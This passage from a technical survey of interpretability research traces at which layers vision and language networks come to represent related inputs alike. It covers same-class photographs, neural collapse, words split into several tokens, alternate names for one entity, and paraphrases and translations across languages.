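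This kind of joining happens throughout the network. Olah and colleagues found that small curve detectors in different orientations combine into a small circle detector in mixed3a, while larger curve detectors combine into a large circle detector in mixed4a. Mirrored pairs become common only in the middle layers. The depth at which a network stops distinguishing two versions of a pattern therefore depends on the pattern's size and complexity.

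*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* places the change later, in the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones. There, networks trained to recognise objects begin to respond similarly to left and right profiles. The two findings are compatible. A convolutional layer keeps a map of positions, so a mirrored photograph activates its detectors in mirrored places, and the layer's activations for the original and mirrored photographs differ entry by entry even if the same detectors are active. A fully connected layer can combine all the positions and remove that difference.

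### Where whole classes gather

The mixed4c layer of InceptionV1 has 512 units at each of 196 positions, so it represents one photograph with about 100,000 numbers. A few units that respond to dog heads have little effect on the distance between two such representations. To find the layer where all the photographs of a class have similar representations, researchers compare the complete hidden states.

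*Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) introduced the approach, and Doimo (2025) describes it at length in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. The data were 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes. At each layer, Doimo found the 30 nearest neighbours of every photograph and calculated what share of them belonged to the same class as the photograph. If the neighbours were random, this share would be about 0.003.

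Doimo also looked for clusters without using the labels. The method estimates how densely the photographs are packed around each point, treats the local maxima as candidate centres, and assigns every other photograph to the same cluster as its nearest neighbour in a denser spot. Two clusters count as separate only if the density between them dips by more than sampling error would explain. Applied to ResNet152, a network of 152 layers with skip connections, the two methods gave this sequence:

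| Layer | Share of neighbours in the same class | Main clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Input | under 0.1 | Light images and dark images |
| 34 | under 0.1 | A single cluster |
| 97 | under 0.1 | Animals and artefacts |
| 142 | 0.10 | Animals and artefacts |
| 145 | 0.2 | Groups such as arachnids, four-wheeled vehicles and similar dog breeds |
| 148 | 0.5 | More such groups, and some single classes |
| 151 | 0.7 | Increasingly single classes |
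| Output | 0.83 | Roughly one cluster per class |

The network first removes groupings that don't help with the task. At layer 34 the photographs have little order of any kind, and a few very plain images, such as a blob on a uniform background, are close to almost all the others. One of them was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 photographs. Broad categories appear next and narrow ones last, but the clusters match the broad categories only weakly. On Doimo's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the split between animals and artefacts reached only 0.22.

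From layer 10 to layer 142, adjacent layers share about 95% of their nearest neighbours, and it takes 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. After layer 142, the overlap falls to 55% in one step. ResNet152 also reduces the resolution of its maps at that step, and Doimo saw smaller disruptions at earlier reductions, so the architecture probably accounts for some of the drop. It can't account for all of the regrouping, because the share of same-class neighbours keeps climbing over the next three blocks of layers.

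It is less clear whether the network itself changes abruptly. Doimo trained linear probes on the same hidden states, and the probes' accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. Accuracy at telling animals from artefacts levelled off at around layer 124, and accuracy on the 300 classes levelled off only after layer 151. So class information builds up gradually, even though the neighbourhoods change late and fast.

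A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the squared distance between any two photographs is between 95 and 105, depending on lighting, pose and background, plus an amount g if they belong to different classes. If g is 2, many of a photograph's nearest neighbours still come from other classes, but if g is 12, every photograph of its own class is nearer than any from another class. So if g grows steadily from layer to layer, the nearest neighbours can stay mostly mixed for many layers and then become sorted by class within a few. A probe can find the direction that separates the classes in much earlier layers, because it is trained on the class labels.

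Doimo found the same late rise in ten convolutional networks from the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families and in GoogLeNet. The rise was later and sharper in deeper networks. In GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, left-facing and right-facing dog heads share a detector about halfway through, but photographs of the same class become neighbours only near the output.

The Vision Transformer, which classifies images by attention over small patches, behaves differently. In the 24-block version that Doimo studied, about 40% of an image's neighbours belonged to its class by block 12, about 58% between blocks 15 and 19, and 75% at the end. Clusters appeared soon after block 7, but they formed only roughly in order from broad categories to narrow ones, since some single classes separated while many animals and objects were still mixed together.

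This contrast may come partly from which positions were used in each network. For the Vision Transformer, Doimo used a single special token that collects information for the final label. This token starts out the same for every photograph, so differences between photographs can reach it only through attention. The convolutional states include every position in the image, with its local detail. The comparison would be more even if both networks were summarized in the same way.

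### Neural collapse and the differences that survive it

A classifier can cluster its states for images of the same class much more tightly than these figures indicate. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described the extreme case and named it neural collapse. They kept training image classifiers after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the states of each class moved closer to their mean, and the class means moved towards being equally far from one another.

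Their measure of variability within classes is

V = trace( W B⁺ ) / C

where C is the number of classes. The matrix W is the covariance of hidden states around the mean of their own class, B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, which works like division. V approaches 0 when the spread within classes becomes negligible compared with the distances between them.

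For hidden states with a single entry, V is the variance within classes divided by C times the variance of the class means. Suppose one class has states 4 and 6 and the other has −4 and −6. The variance within each class is 1 and the variance of the class means is 25, so V = 1/(2 × 25) = 0.02. If further training moves the first class to 4.9 and 5.1 and the second to −4.9 and −5.1, V falls to 0.0002.

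But if every husky in the first class is at 4.9 and every poodle is at 5.1, we can still tell the two breeds apart without error. A low V means that differences within a class are small relative to those between classes. The small differences can still be systematic, and they are absent only if V is exactly 0.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, found almost this pattern. They trained networks on 20 broad categories, such as flowers, each made up of five narrower ones, such as roses and tulips, whose labels the networks never saw. To measure how well a unit separates one subclass from the rest of its category, they used

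(difference between the two means) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

which stays the same if the whole category shrinks. Averaged over 64 networks, the separation of subclasses tended to increase with depth. The spread of each category relative to the full dataset also increased, but then fell sharply in the penultimate layer. The categories had contracted while keeping much of their internal arrangement. This is strong evidence because the measurements come from the training images, which is where neural collapse occurs. They averaged over the five most selective units in each layer, though, so the separation may be confined to a small part of the hidden state.

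Subclasses remain more distinct when they look less alike. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on 13 broad categories of four ImageNet classes each, then tried to recover the original classes by clustering the hidden states within each category. With natural categories, the clusters matched the original classes poorly, but better than chance, at every depth. When they assigned classes to categories at random, so that unrelated objects shared a label, the clusters matched the classes much better, with the largest improvement near the output.

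They suggest that when a category contains unrelated things, the easiest solution for a network is to learn separate features for each and combine them afterwards. That resembles both the dog-head circuit and the clusters of points in small classifiers. They measured new images rather than training images, so their result is weaker evidence about neural collapse itself. But they also cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who merged pairs of classes and could still recover the original classes by clustering after neural collapse had set in.

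The ResNet152 results also fit poorly with complete collapse, in which all class means would be equally far apart and the output could not show which classes resemble each other. Doimo joined the clusters in order of how high the density was between them, and the resulting tree separated mammals from other animals, then dogs, birds and reptiles, with similar breeds side by side. One likely reason the collapse was incomplete is that ordinary training on ImageNet stops well short of the conditions that Papyan and colleagues studied. A ResNet152 that Doimo trained classified only about 77% of its training images correctly.

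### Predicting pixels and matching views

In all these classifiers the output has to indicate the class, so photographs of one class are, unsurprisingly, closest together there. Networks that learn without labels offer a better test of what determines the depth at which such photographs are closest. Acevedo and colleagues compared two such networks, image-gpt-large and DINOv2-large, on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs. Each pair showed different examples of one class, such as two black widow spiders or two accordions.

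Image-gpt works like a language model for pictures. It shrinks an image, reduces its colours to 512 codes, and reads the pixels row by row, predicting each from those before it. DINOv2 trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network that receives a different altered version of the same image, such as another crop.

For each layer, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all tokens and calculated the Information Imbalance between the first photographs of the pairs and the second ones. As with translations, this compares a photograph's neighbours in its own set with its partner's neighbours in the other set, and does not compare the two spiders directly. Lower values mean more similar neighbourhoods.

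| | image-gpt-large | DINOv2-large |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest Information Imbalance | about 0.65 | about 0.35 |
| Relative depth of the lowest value | 0.42 | 1 (last layer) |
| Value at the last layer | about 0.85 | about 0.35 |

With 1,000 pairs, a score of 0.35 corresponds to an average rank of about 175, compared with 500 by chance. The best average rank for image-gpt is about 325. So even DINOv2 preserves only the rough arrangement of the classes, which is reasonable because two photographs of accordions may have little in common apart from the accordion.

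Doimo's results for image-gpt, which use a different measure, agree with this profile. The share of neighbours from the same class rose to 0.35 at layer 20, which would be at a depth of 0.42 in the 48-block version of the model, and fell to 0 by the end of the network. The peak was close to the 0.37 that AlexNet, an early classifier trained with labels, reached at its output. However, the photographs did not form a cluster for each class at any layer. Medium-sized clusters mostly contained either animals or objects, and finer grouping appeared only among close neighbours.

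Acevedo and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training objective, which is plausible. The last layer of image-gpt has to predict the next pixel's colour, so two accordions of different colours need different outputs. Information that the picture shows an accordion is useful for this prediction in earlier layers, but it doesn't have to dominate the final state. DINOv2 has to give matching outputs for two crops of the same accordion photograph, so training favours a last layer that keeps what the crops have in common. This doesn't directly require photographs of two different accordions to match, but features that stay the same under cropping and changes of colour are often features of the object.

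The comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective, however, because the models differ in many other ways. Image-gpt-large has about 1.4 billion parameters and DINOv2-large about 300 million. Image-gpt receives small images with few colours and treats each pixel as a token, while DINOv2 receives larger images in patches. DINOv2 also learned from a much larger collection of photographs.

The direction of attention may also matter. In image-gpt, a pixel receives information only from pixels earlier in the sequence, so the average over tokens includes many from the top of the picture that have no information about what lies below. In DINOv2, every patch can use information from the whole image. This could explain part of the gap in the scores, though it doesn't readily explain why image-gpt gets worse after the middle of the network.

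Other results make some of these alternative explanations for the peak's depth less likely. The Vision Transformer is also a transformer, but its same-class neighbours are most common at the output, so the architecture alone does not put the peak in the middle. Size does not seem to determine the depth either. When Acevedo and colleagues matched photographs with captions, the small, base and large versions of DINOv2 were all most similar to the text at their last layer. Researchers could test the effect of the training objective directly by training one transformer design on the same images with each objective in turn and checking whether the peak moves.

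## One word or name written as different token sequences

A word can reach a language model as one token or as several. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of "young", which is normally a single token. A stray letter turns it into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". Researchers can also override the tokenizer and supply the correct spelling as two tokens, "y" and "oung".

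Each token has its own starting vector, and the vectors for "neg" and "oung" need not resemble the one for "young". In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared long words with scrambled versions, such as "relationship" with "relatinioshp". At layer 0, the vector for the scrambled word's last token was unrelated to that of the original word, even when the scrambling was light.

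Tokenizers often split correctly spelled words too. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it gives "Hawaii" two tokens but "hawaii" four, as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Tokenizers split words in many other languages into more pieces than English words, so the early layers have more to reassemble.

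### How the pieces come together

Attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so a word's last token is the first position where all its pieces are available. For a word in two pieces, a layer does two things there:

u = e + a

v = u + MLP(u)

Here e is the last piece's hidden state before the layer, a is what attention adds, drawn partly from the first piece, and v is the vector passed to the next layer.

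*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) describes these steps as aggregation and retrieval. In Llama 2 7B, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first token in the first two or three layers, and this attention then drops by up to 90%. The MLPs then add vectors close to the whole word's starting vector. When the researchers cancelled only those additions, in about 5% of layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%.

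That result is partly built into the test, because removing vectors that resemble a word makes the hidden state resemble it less. A second test avoids this problem by measuring whether the model can name a country's capital. When the country's name was split into two tokens, the model was correct 88% of the time. Removing the added vectors that matched the country's name reduced this to 41%, while removing the same number at random reduced it to 74%.

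Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps using pairs of split words. "po|or" and "err|or" share their last piece, so e starts out the same. "fo|lder" and "fo|od" share their first piece, so a is nearly the same but e differs. Llama 2 7B reconstructs the first word of each pair well and the second badly, as measured at layer 30 of 32 by the cosine similarity between the split word's last token and the same word as a single token. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" and 0.48 for "error".

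They then patched the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one. For pairs like "poor" and "error", patching the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) closed 53% of the gap between the runs. For pairs like "folder" and "food", the same patch closed 1%, but patching the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore transmits which piece came first, and the MLP combines that information with the last piece. In ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention patch closed only about 6% of the gap, so most of the effect is specific to assembling words.

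Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the MLP looks up a stored word. When they scaled the MLP's output from zero to normal strength, the reconstruction improved smoothly, without the jump they would expect from a lookup. This is weak evidence, because scaling a vector that came from a lookup would also change the later states gradually. Busigin and Pinter may not disagree much with Kaplan and colleagues, who describe the lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word.

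### The layer at which a split word matches the whole

Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words from Wikipedia into two to five pieces and ran them in context through Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B. At each layer they checked whether the last piece's state was closer to the whole word's starting vector than to any other in the vocabulary. In Llama 2, matches were common from layer 8 and peaked around layer 15, at over 80% of the words. About 93% of the words matched in at least one layer.

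Kaplan and colleagues used another test for words that have no single token. They inserted the last token's hidden state into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word, a technique from *Patchscopes* (2024). With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 repeated 64% of the words correctly. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state led to a correct repetition. Either the model never assembles these words fully, or their states don't work as input to the first layer.

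These tests and the patching experiments give quite different depths for the same model:

| Test in Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Source | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the last token's state closes 80% of the gap, two pieces | Busigin and Pinter | Layer 2 |
| The same, six pieces | Busigin and Pinter | Layer 6 |
| The model can repeat a word from its last token's state | Kaplan and colleagues | Best at layers 5–7 |
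| The state is closest to the whole word's starting vector | Kaplan and colleagues | Best around layer 15 |

The results are compatible because the tests have different requirements. By layer 2, the last position has received enough information for later layers to finish reconstructing the word. Resembling the starting vector is a stricter requirement, and a hidden state could represent the word well without meeting it. The patching result is more informative about where the model combines the pieces of a word, but it covers only words that also exist as single tokens.

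Splitting a word into three pieces instead of two adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one. The middle positions pass information to the last token. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at all the middle positions with those from a failed run, the similarity at the last token fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten, possibly because they must first identify the previous token, though the study did not test this. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that the first attention layer of GPT-2,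 which learns its position vectors, already favours nearby and related tokens. Models with learned position vectors may therefore start the process just as early but need more layers to finish it.

With some splits, the model fails altogether to reconstruct the word. After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet", whereas "ad|vanced" leads to almost the same predictions as the whole word, such as "technology". Even among the best-reconstructed fifth of split words, the most likely next token matched the whole word's only 78% of the time.

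### What happens at the other positions

A whole word occupies one position and a split word several, and only the last of these comes to match. Kaplan and colleagues showed how sharp this difference is by testing whether a hidden state reveals that its tokens form a real word. A nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished real words from shuffled pieces with 89% accuracy at the last token, but with only 61% at the one before it. (Chance was 50%.)

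As the last token of a word or name comes to represent the whole, it seems to lose information about the individual tokens. In the erasure study, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify a token and its neighbours from a single hidden state. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word split into several tokens, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell steeply in the early layers (measured from layer 1 to layer 9). The drop was much weaker or absent at first and middle tokens. When a name was a single token, probes could still identify the token before it with nearly 100% accuracy.

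They used this drop to search Wikipedia articles for token sequences that Llama 2 treats as units. Of the roughly 1,800 sequences they found, 45% were words or names split into several tokens, but the search missed more than 98% of such words and names in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences found were split words or names. Erasure is therefore clear on average, but it is a poor way to tell whether a model treats a particular word as a unit.

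"Erasure" is also too strong, because a failed linear probe does not show that the information is gone. A model that repeats "northeastern" from the last token's state has to produce all four tokens, so it must be able to recover them from either a direct trace or the word's identity. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found that last-token states in Llama 2 contain meaning and spelling in partly separate directions. Using one set of directions, sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were 80% accurate, compared with 47% using the unfiltered states. Another set worked better for sums such as coding − code + dance = dancing. However, many of the words in these tests are probably single tokens, and the earlier study found no erasure for single-token words.

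The separate tokens of a word remain useful at their own positions. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified two groups of attention heads that copy earlier text. When the model is about to copy "window|p|ane", token-copying heads attend to "window", the next token they need, while word-copying heads attend to "ane", where the whole word is available. With 32 of the token-copying heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Disabling the word-copying heads instead made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at exact copying.

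Averaging the hidden states of the four tokens in "northeastern" mixes the last one, which represents the whole word, with three that represent only fragments. The average can therefore hide a nearly complete match at the last token.

### Misspellings and unusual splits

Typos are harder to undo than clean splits, because some of the letters are wrong as well. When Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the last token's representation matched the intended word in about 40% of cases, half the rate for clean splits. The match rate again peaked around layer 15.

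Wei and colleagues found that lightly scrambled words became almost identical to the originals by the final layer of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Fully scrambled words, with only the first and last letters in place, had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the originals. That may be little better than no match, since Busigin and Pinter found that a different word sharing one piece scored about 0.43, though in another model. Removing the words around a scrambled word made little difference, which suggests that the models rely mostly on the letters.

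Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to typos but not to correctly spelled words split into different tokens. They found many in the middle layers of every model, along with many in the early layers of Gemma 2 and the late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. But it's doubtful that these neurons specialise in repairing typos, because switching them off in the smallest Gemma model reduced accuracy on a vocabulary task about as much without typos (from 1.00 to 0.84) as with them (from 0.86 to 0.73).

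Models perform fairly well on text split into tokens in ways not used in training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that, on 20 English benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance with randomly split text and 90.8% with text supplied letter by letter. OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. English is a favourable case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested random splitting in 27 languages. On average, Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% of its performance, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7%.

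Models can answer well when a word is split into unusual tokens but still treat it differently from the usual version. When models without instruction training received a correctly spelled question letter by letter, they often understood it but replied in misspelled English, such as "I aam glade". Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models treat the unusual split as a spelling mistake, so some information about the split must remain after they combine the letters into words. This information can also help models count letters. Llama 3.1 8B counted the letters in a word correctly 73.5% of the time when it received them separately, compared with 66.5% otherwise.

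### Different names for one person or place

To connect a nickname with an official name, a model must have learned that both refer to the same thing, or infer it from context. Combining the tokens within each name isn't enough, because the two names may have no letters in common. Researchers have measured little about where in the network such names come to share a representation.

The most direct evidence comes from *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected sentences that mention the same entity in different ways and tested whether the hidden states at the last token of each mention formed a cluster. They gave the model each sentence twice and used the mention in the second copy, so that its hidden state could reflect the whole sentence. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 0.3 at layer 0 to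 0.81 at layer 8, several layers after the model combines the pieces of a single word, and then declined.

The score overstates how similar the full hidden states are because Sakata and colleagues first reduced them to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find directions that separate the groups. The rest of the sentence may also help identify the entity, whatever name is used. The clusters were weaker when the names looked very different. The score was only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

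Llama 2's answers showed a similar pattern. Sakata and colleagues asked it when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, using several names for each organisation. Its answers agreed 71% of the time when the names looked alike and 39% when they did not. Unusual names may also be rarer in the training data, so the model may simply know less about them.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report that different forms of a name come to share a representation much earlier in the network. For each of 200 well-known entities, they looked for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to its name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. One neuron ranked first for most spellings of "Barack Obama", another for both "FBI" and its full form, and another for "Paris" in several scripts. Reversing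 the Obama neuron's output and tripling its strength cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal level, but barely affected recall of facts about Trump.

Some of these neurons may respond to a word in the name rather than to the entity. One neuron ranked first for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, another for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and a third for Troy and Helen of Troy. Shared words can't fully explain the results, since Mexico and New Mexico had different neurons and the scripts for "Paris" share no letters. But Yona and colleagues tested variants of only a few names, and in four models from other families the same neuron ranked first in only 30% to 50% of such tests. Neither study swapped hidden states between two names for one entity, so it is unknown whether "the Big Apple" and "New York City" become causally interchangeable at any layer.

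### Is a matching word a matching meaning?

When the representation of "y|oung" comes to match that of "young", the model has identified the word. This doesn't necessarily involve the word's meaning, since an arbitrary label for each word could produce the same match. Having the model repeat a word from its hidden state likewise tests only whether it has identified the word. The test with capital cities goes further, because the model used the assembled name to retrieve a fact about the country.

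The same word can also have different meanings. Sakata and colleagues found that mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 of Llama 2 but clearly separate by layer 8. Over the same layers, different names for one entity moved together. Word assembly gives the model a common starting point for different spellings, but the model still has to add knowledge and context to establish whether two words mean the same thing.

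## Paraphrases and translations of a sentence

A sentence and its translation may have no words in common, and a good paraphrase may repeat only a few. To represent the sentences in either pair alike, a language model has to combine the meanings of many words, which takes more than joining the pieces of a single word. Some researchers find that translations have similar neighbours in the middle layers, while others find that sentences remain grouped by language in every layer. Both findings are probably right, though they appear to conflict, because a model can arrange the sentences of two languages in much the same pattern but in slightly different places.

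### Translations in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues took between 1,000 and 3,000 sentence pairs per language from a collection of translated books. Each pair consisted of an English sentence and its Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian counterpart, and the sentences were 40 to 80 tokens long. They ran each sentence through DeepSeek-V3 separately. For the main comparisons, they averaged the hidden states of the last 20 tokens at each layer and calculated the Information Imbalance between the two languages.

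The Information Imbalance, which is lower when neighbourhoods are more similar, was lowest at a relative depth of about 0.6. It stayed very low until about 0.9. In a 61-layer model, this range covers roughly layers 37 to 55. The imbalance then rose towards the output, but was still lower at the last layer than at the first. CKA and the mutual-neighbour score, which are higher when representations are more similar, peaked in the central layers.

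The mutual-neighbour score depends strongly on how a sentence's tokens are summarised. For English and Italian, it peaked at about 0.4 with averaged tokens, 0.2 with concatenated tokens and 0.1 with the last token alone. Even with averaged tokens at the best layer, more than half of a sentence's nearest neighbours differed between the two languages.

CKA misleadingly showed very high similarity for concatenated tokens in the earliest layers, where the other two measures found little. Concatenating twenty hidden states of DeepSeek-V3 gives a vector of 143,360 numbers, and random vectors of that length would have a CKA of about 0.98 even with 3,000 sentences.

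Acevedo and colleagues conclude from the weak result for the last token that meaning is spread over many tokens. To examine this, they measured how well the last token's neighbourhoods predicted those of earlier tokens in the same sentences. In the first layers, the last token's neighbourhoods predicted almost nothing about those of a token five positions back. The prediction was best at depths of 0.6 to 0.9, nearly the same layers in which translations matched. However, averaging 20 noisy states reduces the noise, so it could help even if every token carried the same information about the sentence.

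Smaller models, Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, also gave curves of similar shape for English and Italian. Among them, the larger models had lower scores, mostly in the inner layers, and reached their lowest point slightly earlier. Representations also matched across models. When Llama 3 8B processed English sentences and DeepSeek-V3 processed their Hungarian translations, a central layer of Llama matched DeepSeek best at depths of about 0.45 to 0.8.

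### Why English predicts other languages better

In DeepSeek-V3, the English neighbourhoods predicted the Italian ones better than the reverse. The gap was clearest in the last quarter of the network. There was a smaller gap at a relative depth of about 0.2, and in the very first layers Italian predicted English slightly better. Around the middle, where the match was best, the two languages predicted each other equally well. The overall pattern was the same for other languages. English was also the better predictor in the last quarter of Llama 3 8B, although the gap closed at the final layer.

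When one representation contains distinctions that another lacks, it usually predicts the other better than the other predicts it. Acevedo and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave the same English sentences to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B. In the second half of the networks, DeepSeek-V3's hidden states predicted Llama's far better than Llama's predicted DeepSeek-V3's. By analogy, the late English states probably contain more detail than the Italian ones, perhaps because the models learned from much more English text. This is not evidence that the model translates Italian into English.

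### Paraphrases and sentences with the same grammar

Paraphrases remove the difference in language and leave differences in wording and grammar. In their 2026 study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Acevedo and colleagues compared them with pairs that have the same grammar but unrelated meanings, which they call syntax twins. For example:

- Original: "We must carefully observe the rules."
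- Paraphrase: "The rules must be followed with care."
- Syntax twin: "We can barely see the stars."

Language models wrote 2,098 original sentences of six to ten words, following 96 sequences of parts of speech, and then the twins and paraphrases. The similarity score is 1 minus the average Information Imbalance in the two directions. It is about 0 for unrelated sets and almost exactly 1 for sets with the same nearest neighbours.

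With concatenated tokens, twins scored above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Averaging the tokens lowered the score, but it stayed above 0.4. A score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 315 among 2,098 sentences, so it allows considerable disagreement about neighbours. Reaching that score also doesn't require much grammatical analysis. Each sequence has about 22 original sentences, and two sentences with the same sequence have articles and prepositions in the same positions. Concatenated hidden states can therefore match from the first layer because similar kinds of words line up.

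The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the early layers still reflect the different words and word orders, which the network then combines into a similar meaning. The late layers keep this meaning almost to the end.

One reason is that the residual stream preserves whatever later layers do not cancel. The meaning is also useful for prediction, since the topic of a sentence helps predict what comes next. The similarity probably drops at the last layer because that layer finishes preparing each prediction. The next word after "followed" might be "with", and the next word after "observe" might be "the", so the final states at these positions differ even though the sentences mean the same thing.

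The similarity of translations followed nearly the same curve as that of paraphrases, and was slightly higher. We might have expected translations to diverge sooner, because the model has to prepare words in different languages. A likely explanation for the result is that preparing Chinese words moves all the Chinese sentences in the same direction. Their neighbours then stay the same, so the move does not affect the score.

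Shared meaning persists into the late layers of only some models. Qwen2-7B behaved much like DeepSeek-V3, but in Gemma 3 12B the similarity between the representations of paraphrases peaked much earlier and then dropped to its lowest point.

### Removing the average of a sentence's translations

To test whether meaning lies along particular directions, Acevedo and colleagues translated each original sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They averaged the six hidden states to obtain a vector t, and removed the part of the English state x that lies along it:

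x′ = x − (x·t / |t|²) t

For example, if x = (3, 4) and t = (2, 0), then x′ = (0, 4). Subtracting t itself would be a mistake because, if neither a sentence nor its paraphrase contained t, the subtraction would give them a new component in common. Acevedo and colleagues saw this false similarity in the early layers when they subtracted a Spanish translation directly.

Removing the component along t greatly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Using the translations of an unrelated sentence reduced the similarity less. Doing the same for grammar, with an average over sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech, removed much of the similarity between twins.

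Two further tests show the effects more directly. In one, a linear classifier identified which of the 96 sequences a sentence followed. In the other, the researchers checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest by cosine similarity. The figures are for the best layer of DeepSeek-V3:

| Component removed | Sequence identified | Paraphrase among the closest three |
|---|---|---|
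| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average of the sentence's translations | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Average of another sentence's translations | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Average of sentences with the same grammar | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average of sentences with different grammar | 0.81 | 0.85 |

This is stronger evidence than similar neighbourhoods, because the average contains no English sentence yet captures part of what two English sentences have in common. The languages must therefore encode some of that content along the same directions. But a score of 0.66 is still far above chance, so much of the shared meaning lies in other directions. In the central layers, after the overall mean is subtracted, the grammar and translation averages together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a hidden state.

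The separation between grammar and meaning is also only partial. Removing the translation average affected the similarity of twins no more than removing an unrelated average did. But removing the grammar average reduced the similarity of paraphrases' neighbourhoods, although it made the paraphrases slightly easier to find. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that grammar carries some information that meaning depends on, such as the position of a noun relative to its verb. They did not alter hidden states while the model was generating text, so the study does not show whether replacing one paraphrase's hidden states with another's would change the output.

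### Sentences that stay with their own language

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenge the idea that middle layers are independent of language. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens to get one vector per sentence, then averaged the vectors for each language to find its centre. They then checked which of the three centres each sentence was closest to by cosine distance.

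| Layer | Portuguese sentences nearest the Portuguese centre | Spanish sentences nearest the Spanish centre | French sentences nearest the French centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 97.6% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The 96.5% for Spanish at layer 2 was the lowest figure at any layer. With transcripts of TED talks instead of parliamentary debates, the lowest was 92%.

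Martins and Dunn also trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the hidden states of a million other sentences. Its average F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. Thai, which has its own script, scored 0.99 or more. Hindi scored about 0.75, because the classifier confused it with other languages written in the same script.

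Some of the information about language in the hidden states could come from the tokens, since many words occur in only one language. Martins and Dunn separated spelling from context by using 70 sentences valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They placed a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one, but measured only the hidden states of the ambiguous sentence. These states generally moved towards the language of the sentence before, so the model adds information about language that the ambiguous sentence's tokens alone do not provide.

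This experiment also shows a weakness of measuring distance to a centre. At layer 15, all the ambiguous sentences were closest to the French centre, even when they followed a Spanish or Portuguese sentence. The centres came from parliamentary debates and the test sentences from news reports, so differences in length or subject may have affected the distances more than language did.

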